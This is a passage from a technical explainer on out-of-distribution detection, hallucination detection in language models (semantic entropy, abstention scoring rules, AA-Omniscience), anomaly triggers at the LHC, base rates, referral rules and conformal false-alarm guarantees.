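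Even the total probability over all wordings measures only how often the model would give an answer, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it nearly every time. The probability of an answer is also conditional on the prompt, so it needn't be low when the prompt is unfamiliar. The likelihood of the prompt also falls as the text gets longer, which is why, in the earlier example, Llama 2 assigned short film reviews a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts it had trained on.

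### Unfamiliar documents in summarization and translation

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether perplexity can detect unfamiliar documents. They trained a model to summarize BBC news articles, then gave it other news, Reddit stories and chat transcripts, and measured the perplexity of its summaries. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, meaning their summaries tended to have slightly lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Stock sentences like this are easy to predict word by word, which may be one reason perplexity didn't work as a detector here.

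As a replacement, the researchers used the model's internal representations. They averaged these over all the tokens of a summary to get a single vector w, fitted one bell curve to the vectors of the training summaries, and fitted another to summaries that the model wrote for general web pages. The score is the difference between two Mahalanobis distances:

relative distance = MD_training(w) − MD_background(w).

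A high score means the summary looks more like the model's output for general web pages than like a BBC summary. The background term has the same purpose as in the likelihood ratio from the earlier work Ren led on bacterial DNA. The table gives AUROCs for the summarizer and for an English–French translation model.

| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
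| CNN and Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Reddit stories (summaries) | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat transcripts (summaries) | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Medical texts (translation) | 0.363 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Film subtitles (translation) | 0.359 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| Legal texts (translation) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

None of the methods could flag legal texts as unusual, probably because these texts share so many words with the training data. This did little harm, since the model translated them well.

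That case shows why refusing every unfamiliar document would be wasteful. The researchers also tried to predict the quality of each output and abstain only when it was likely to be poor, which they call selective generation. People rated 400 summaries from four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

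| Score | τ, BBC articles only | τ, all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Perplexity helps to find the worse summaries of familiar articles, while distance finds the kinds of document the model handles badly. On chat transcripts alone, perplexity's τ was only 0.068. The researchers combined the two scores by adding their percentiles. As the system abstained more often, the combined score removed Reddit stories and chat transcripts first and kept nearly all the news articles until it had discarded more than 30% of the documents. The improvement was modest. Ignoring ties, the combined score's τ of 0.415 means that it puts about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 65% for perplexity.

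### Grouping answers by meaning

Ren's method needs a clear set of training documents to compare with, but people ask chatbots about almost anything. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies, to detect what it calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

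The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A second language model judges this.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ_c P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

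The main version calculates P(c) from the probabilities of the sampled strings, adjusted for length. A simpler "discrete" version estimates P(c) as the share of samples in each group. It works about as well and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, which some companies keep private.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when each of three bridges opened, and it words every answer differently. An entropy that treats each string as a separate answer can't tell the three cases apart:

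| Years in the ten answers | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 ten times | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 1932 six times, 1930 three times, 1923 once | 3.32 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Ten different years | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

For the second bridge, the sum is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. A system that abstains when the sum exceeds 1 bit would answer only the question about the first bridge.

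Farquhar and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, on five sets of questions about trivia, biology, mathematics and other subjects. They compared methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's representations to predict errors reached 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

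Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies can differ by mentioning different facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. High entropy over these answers and the original claim identified false claims better than GPT-4's own judgement of whether the claim was true.

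The grouping can separate compatible answers. When a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the program put them in separate groups because a year doesn't entail a date, which gave a correct answer a high entropy. A question with many right answers, such as "Name a French city", would also get a high entropy, since the method does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

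### Later tests and cheaper versions

Results on newer models have been mixed. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets and four Llama and Qwen models. On question answering, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.66. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, scored higher on all four models, at 0.67 to 0.76. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similarly low AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on another benchmark, and 0.825 for a system that combines it with 30 other features.

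But Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured 0.75 to 0.88 for semantic entropy on trivia questions, using four small models. For one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, they measured 0.88, while *OpenHalDet* measured only 0.66 on question answering. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Two of the eight question sets in *OpenHalDet* are multiple choice, so there are few paraphrases to group and semantic entropy loses its main advantage. *OpenHalDet* also uses five samples per question instead of ten, which makes the estimate coarser, and the discrete version can then take only seven values.

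Sampling and comparing many answers also takes a lot of compute. A semantic entropy probe avoids this by using a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal representation, whether the semantic entropy would be high. In tests by Li and colleagues, the probe matched or beat semantic entropy on question answering with all four models. On one Llama model it scored 0.81, compared with 0.63 for the entropy it was trained to predict. The probe may be detecting other signs of error, or smoothing out the noise from using only five samples.

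### Consistent mistakes

A more basic problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said that the method won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such mistakes are. It counted an error as consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Among nine Llama and Qwen models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve, though the largest model tested had only 72 billion parameters.

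Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and consistent errors with AUROCs of 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when all the sampled answers mean the same thing. Other methods also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative because they don't rely on repeated samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of a classifier using the model's internal representations fell from 0.925 on inconsistent errors to 0.792 on consistent ones.

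A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, trained another classifier on the second model's representations and combined the two classifiers' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866.

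Phillips and colleagues found that a Qwen model gave many wrong trivia answers with a semantic entropy of zero. They added a probe, trained on labelled examples, to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then set a threshold to keep the error rate among answered questions below a chosen target. On biomedical questions, a Mistral model using entropy alone had to refuse almost every question to get its error rate down to 15%. With the probe, it could answer a useful share of the questions at that error rate. However, the probe needs labelled answers, and Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe may do worse on new kinds of question.

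### Scoring rules that reward guessing

These detectors check a model from outside, but a model could also learn to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

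Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns the distribution of text. Suppose E is the set of plausible false statements and V the set of valid ones. We can turn the model into a detector of false statements by accepting only those with a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 · error rate of the detector − |V|/|E| − δ.

The detector's error rate is its error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the detector can't recognize true ones that were absent from training, and a calibrated model will get many of them wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can still avoid all errors by answering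 only what it knows and otherwise saying "I don't know", but such a model isn't calibrated in this sense.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

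Suppose instead that an error costs λ points. Answering is better than abstaining if

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ).

To encourage answers only above a confidence of t, a test should therefore set the penalty for a wrong answer at λ = t/(1 − t). The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for 75%; a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a single model can answer more readily on some tests than on others.

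The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper doesn't test how much of the problem incentives explain, for instance by training models under different scoring rules. Following the rule also requires an accurate estimate of p, the probability that the model's answer is correct. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning.

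### How often leading models guess

In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test made up of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. Soon after the launch, only four of 40 models had a positive total, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 on a scale from −100 to 100.

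The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that were wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. It measures guessing only approximately, because lucky guesses count as correct and misconceptions count as hallucinations. Rates also depend on the effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The figures below are from October and November 2026. The 59% comes from Artificial Analysis's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the rates for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

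| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The large differences show that frequent guessing is avoidable in current models. OpenAI's models have also improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The 51% isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

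Other definitions give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% about three hours later.

A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience doesn't necessarily mean a model's answers are reliable, because the rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20 = 60%, but only 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model answers 30 correctly, gets 14 wrong and abstains on 56. Its hallucination rate is 14/70 = 20%, but 32% of the answers it gives are wrong.

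The current leader by total score, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, resembles the first model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a total score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Its lead depends on a scoring rule that deducts no more for an error than it awards for a correct answer. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, though a model might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

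## Particle collisions and the choice of threshold

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, a rejected collision was lost permanently, whereas a hospital can repeat a flagged scan and a user can ask a language model the same question again. Protons met 40 million times per second inside each of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, CMS and ATLAS. CMS could store only about 1,000 of these events per second for detailed analysis, according to *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024).

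A system called the trigger decides in two stages which events to keep. The first, level 1, runs on programmable chips and has about four microseconds to decide on each event. It cuts 40 million events per second to about 100,000. The second runs on ordinary processors and keeps about one in a hundred of the events that pass level 1.

The usual level-1 rules select what physicists expect to be interesting, such as very energetic particles. CMS had 141 of these rules, according to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). If a new kind of particle fitted none of them, nobody would see it. Both detectors therefore added triggers that keep unusual events.

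### Scoring a collision in 50 nanoseconds

AXOL1TL, the first of these triggers at CMS, is a variational autoencoder. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to ten jets (narrow sprays of particles), four electrons or photons, and four muons. It also uses the missing energy, an imbalance that can mean a particle escaped undetected. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen collisions, nearly all of which are ordinary.

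Running the whole autoencoder would have taken too long, so the first version used only the encoder. It turns each event into eight bell curves, and the score is the sum of their squared means, μ₁² + … + μ₈². Training pulls the means of ordinary events towards zero. If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 2, and if one is 3 and the rest are zero, the score is 9. The score leaves out the reconstruction error, which directly measures how well the model can rebuild the event. The fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that for most simulated signals, it catches a larger share of the signal than the fourth version at the same event rate.

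CICADA, the second CMS trigger, uses a map of 18 × 14 energy readings, taken before other programs have identified any jets or particles. A large autoencoder learns to reconstruct ordinary maps, and a much smaller network then learns to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so only the small network has to run on the chip. CICADA can detect many faint deposits of energy that do not form a jet.

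ATLAS built GELATO, which has a model at each stage of the trigger. The next table combines details from Gandrakota, Quinnan (2024), Sugizaki (2025) in *GELATO*, and *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026).

| Trigger | Inputs | Score | Time | First used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL (CMS) | 10 jets, 4 electrons or photons, 4 muons, missing energy | Squared means, later reconstruction error | 50 ns | May 2024 |
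| CICADA (CMS) | 252 energy readings | Predicted reconstruction error | 81 ns | October 2024 |
| GELATO, level 1 (ATLAS) | 6 jets, 4 taus, 4 muons, missing energy | Distance of the code from the starting distribution | 25 ns | May 2025 |
| GELATO, second stage (ATLAS) | 6 jets, 3 electrons, 3 photons, 3 muons, missing energy | Reconstruction error | About 100 ms | June 2025 |

### A threshold set by storage

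These teams chose the threshold according to how many extra events they could accept, so they didn't have to estimate how common new particles are or what they look like. GELATO's target is 500 additional events per second at level 1 and 10 at the second stage. If no other trigger selected the same events, the level-1 threshold would be the score that one collision in 80,000 exceeds. CICADA's allowance at its medium threshold was about 150 events per second that no other trigger selected.

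CMS also ran AXOL1TL with five thresholds at once, from "very loose" to "very tight". It stored minimal information about events above the middle threshold and fully reconstructed those above the tightest. Using several thresholds is a useful option whenever there is a possible response that takes less work than a full investigation.

A budget fixes how many events the trigger keeps, but the trigger will fill it even if every collision is ordinary. A tight budget also loses most of the events the trigger is meant to catch. In simulations, Sugizaki reports that GELATO's first stage caught 5% to 70% of various hypothetical signals when it was allowed 1,000 extra events per second. The second stage, limited to 10 per second, kept 3% to 30% of the signal events that reached it. Together, the two stages therefore keep at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of a signal's events. If no other trigger would select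 that signal, this is still much better than keeping none of them.

Some of the quota also goes to events that other rules would have kept anyway. In 2024 the two CMS triggers selected more than four billion events, of which almost 740 million, or fewer than one in five, were missed by every other level-1 rule. The CMS Collaboration acknowledges that both models tend to select events with many particles and high energies, which the ordinary rules usually collect. A second ATLAS trigger, described by Martínez Suárez (2026) in *ARTEMIS*, addresses this by ignoring events with very energetic particles, so the same quota allows a lower score threshold for the remaining events.

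The score distribution can also drift, for example when more protons collide at the same moment. With a fixed threshold, the system could then flag far too many events or almost none. CMS chose its thresholds by event rate, which limited this problem, but the models still need monitoring and retraining.

### What the triggers have found

ATLAS introduced GELATO gradually in spring 2025, first monitoring its decisions without acting on them, then letting through about one event per second. *R&D Monte Carlo Sample Request towards a GELATO Analysis* (Addepalli, 2026) reports that GELATO was running at its target rates in 2026. Giacalone gives rates of 1 event per second at level 1 and 0.1 at the second stage, but these match the 2025 commissioning rates and may be out of date. One of the highest-scoring early events contained four jets, three electrons and a muon, which is unusual, but a single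 event can't establish a new particle.

The best evidence that the scores are meaningful comes from known particles. In events selected by AXOL1TL, pairs of muons show clear peaks at the masses of the J/ψ particle and the Z boson, though the model was given no information about either. The Z boson is rarer and heavier, and the trigger favoured it more strongly. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, notes that this is not a search for new physics. As of that paper, CMS had not yet searched the trigger's data for signals that ordinary triggers can't select.

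CMS's anomaly searches on data recorded from 2016 to 2018 needed a different kind of threshold. The physicists looked for pairs of unusual jets whose combined mass clustered around one value, which would suggest a new heavy particle. One method scored jets with an autoencoder, which would tend to flag events of very high mass just because they are rare. The researchers therefore varied the threshold with mass, keeping the most anomalous 1% of events at each mass and leaving the shape of the mass spectrum unchanged. Anyone whose ordinary inputs include rare groups could likewise set a separate threshold for each group.

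Other methods trained a classifier to distinguish events near a given mass from events expected to be nearly pure background, which requires no model of the novel events. The classifier found top quarks without labels, and further analysis recovered their mass of about 173 GeV. But in the search for new particles, none of the five methods found an excess above three standard deviations (3σ).

Even a larger excess would need checking. Chance alone produces a 3σ excess about once in 740 tries, so a search of 100 independent places has a 13% chance of finding at least one. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) argues that anomaly detection is for screening, not discovery. Anything it flags should go to an ordinary search on independent data, where the excess must reach 5σ after correction for the number of places searched.

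CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030, so it will produce no new collisions until then.

### When anomalies are rare

A detector can raise many false alarms if the flagged inputs are only saved to disk, but not if people have to review them. Suppose 100,000 inputs include 100 anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalies and falsely flags 5% of the ordinary inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false ones, so 1.9% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

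This is a very good detector by the usual measure. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are real does:

| Anomalies per 100,000 inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
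| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

Many test sets contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a detector can look far more useful in a paper than it will be in a factory where one part in a thousand is faulty.

A stricter threshold increases the share of alarms that are real, but it also causes the detector to miss more anomalies. If the same detector falsely flags only 0.1% of ordinary inputs, it raises 158 alarms, of which 37% are real, and catches only 58 of the 100 anomalies.

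A second check is often the better option. Suppose a slower test, again with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, is run on the original 5,090 alarms. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about 90 true alarms and 250 false ones remain, so 27% of the remaining alarms are real. The LHC's two-stage triggers work in a similar way. Independence is a strong assumption, because two autoencoders trained on the same data may well wrongly flag the same ordinary events.

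The original alarms are still useful, because an input that raised one is 19 times as likely to be an anomaly as a random input. If checking an alarm costs €1 and each anomaly found saves €1,000, checking all 5,090 saves far more than it costs.

### Pricing errors and referrals

Chow's rule makes this kind of comparison for a classifier that can refer an input to a person. Suppose an error costs 1, a referral costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p_max, answering costs 1 − p_max on average, so the classifier should refer when

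1 − p_max > c, or p_max < 1 − c.

If a wrong answer costs €2,000 and a specialist's opinion costs €100, then c = 0.05, and the system should refer the case whenever the top class has a probability below 95%. The cost–loss rule in the weather section is similar.

This form of the rule assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong on 3% of such cases, the expected loss from a referral is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, and the threshold drops to 92%. It might drop further for hard cases, where specialists also err more often.

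A more serious problem is that the rule assumes p_max is accurate. If a classifier of cats and dogs assigns a 99% probability of "dog" to an aeroplane, the rule will never refer it under these costs. Smyth's "unknown" state is one remedy. In the antenna example, it lowered the probability of a failed tachometer from 90% to 45% when the input was unusual. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the system would refer that case instead of accepting the diagnosis.

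Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm an error would do, but people can handle only a limited number of cases. The operator can then fix the share of cases left to the model and refer those with the worst scores to people. Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, does this for a diffusion model that simulates magnetized fluids step by step. The model runs a simulation forward and then backward, and the mismatch with the starting state serves as a score. Dropping the worst 20% of predictions by this score reduced the average error by 15%, three times the reduction from ranking predictions only by how far ahead they were.

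### Guaranteeing a false alarm rate

A raw log-likelihood of −100 means little by itself. A conformal p-value turns it into a statement about false alarms by comparing it with n ordinary inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set. If s is the score and lower means more unusual,

u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1).

Suppose nine calibration inputs have log-likelihoods of −120, −90, −85, −82, −80, −78, −75, −71 and −66. A new input at −100 has one calibration score below it, so u = 2/10 = 0.2. An input at −500 has none, so u = 1/10 = 0.1.

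If the new input is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes last is 10%. In general, flagging every input with u ≤ t gives a false alarm rate of at most t. This bound holds for any distribution and any model, good or bad, as long as the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes. The bound would not cover scans from this year's machine if the calibration scans came from last year's.

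With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With nine, that is 10%, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate can't flag any new input, however strange it is. A 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration inputs, a 0.1% rate requires at least 999, and GELATO's rate of one in 80,000 requires at least 79,999.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but most operators have just one. With 19 calibration inputs and t = 5%, the system flags anything that scores below all 19. If those 19 include no moderately unusual inputs, it will flag too many normal ones. The chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 999 calibration inputs, the rate will nearly always be between 3.5% and 6.5%. The radiotherapy check, with 49 normal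 patients, is much closer to the first case. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% or 99% of calibration sets, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

P-values can also be used to address the base-rate problem. The false discovery rate is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. To keep it below ρ when testing m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kρ/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. A threshold of t produces at most about mt false alarms, which is a share mt/k of the k inputs flagged, and this share equals ρ when t = kρ/m. If few p-values are very small, the threshold automatically becomes stricter.

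Bates and colleagues prove that this still works on average with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. The method needs a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. For example, flagging 100 of 100,000 inputs with a false discovery rate of 10% requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration inputs.

None of this guarantees that the system will detect anomalies. A random number is a valid score, and with t = 5% it would flag 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of anomalies. The likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 would also meet the false-alarm guarantee, but it would give most images of house numbers large p-values, so they would not be flagged.

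### What can be guaranteed about detection

Any guarantee about detection requires some assumption about where anomalies can occur. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions are enough. Their learner is trained only on ordinary examples and must find a rule whose error rate on a mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs is as close as desired to the lowest possible.

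Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this is impossible even when ordinary and OOD inputs never overlap, although a perfect detector then exists. The result holds with no limit on the number of examples, because any finite set leaves gaps, and without further assumptions an input in a gap could be either ordinary or OOD.

The task becomes possible if every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from all the ordinary ones. The learner can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. With training inputs at 1, 2 and 4 and τ = 0.5, it accepts values from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 3.5 to 4.5. It never accepts an OOD input, because none lies within τ of an ordinary one. It flags 3, which may be an ordinary input, but such errors become rarer with more training examples. If the ordinary inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, one can say in advance how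 many examples are enough. Otherwise the number depends on the unknown distribution.

Two other assumptions also work when the distributions don't overlap:

- The density of either the ordinary or the OOD inputs is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change.
- The ordinary inputs have a density and fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. In this case, the number of examples needed can't be known in advance.

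Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have such properties. This is plausible for aeroplanes among cats and dogs, especially after a good encoder has separated them, but less plausible for near OOD inputs. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, so no useful τ existed. An operator can check the false alarm rate with ordinary data, but has no comparable way to check τ before anomalies arrive.

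### Does the unusual part matter?

A robot that stops for every unusual input will stop more often than necessary, even if it detects those inputs perfectly. A new poster in a corridor, for example, makes the camera image unusual but doesn't affect whether the robot will hit something. *Robustness to out-of-distribution inputs via task-aware generative uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures how much the unfamiliar input affects the robot's prediction of a collision.

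Their method uses a generative model to replace the camera image with familiar images that could correspond to it, then makes a prediction from each. For the poster, the familiar images might differ in what hangs on the wall, but all show a clear floor, so the predictions agree and the robot can continue. For an unfamiliar object on the floor, some images might show a box and others a shadow, so the predictions disagree and the robot should slow down or ask for help.

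In simulated and real tests, this improved four standard ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. For a given share of crashes avoided, the robot could drive itself for more of the time. This is a better measure of success than AUROC because it counts both the crashes that alarms prevent and the driving time lost to interruptions. The method depends on the generative model preserving the details that matter for driving safely. If the model replaced every strange obstacle with empty floor, as the medical models replace tumours with healthy tissue, the robot would be confident in the wrong decision.

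Irrelevant alarms also do harm by changing how people respond to relevant ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton report that about 90% of participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. The hospital study is observational, so busy shifts could explain part of the delay.

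Suppose staff behaved like those participants in the base-rate example and couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. With the looser threshold, 1.9% of the 5,090 alarms are real, so staff would check about 95 alarms and find about two anomalies. With the stricter threshold, 37% of the 158 alarms are real, so they would check about 58 and find about 21 anomalies, even though the detector catches 58 anomalies instead of 95.
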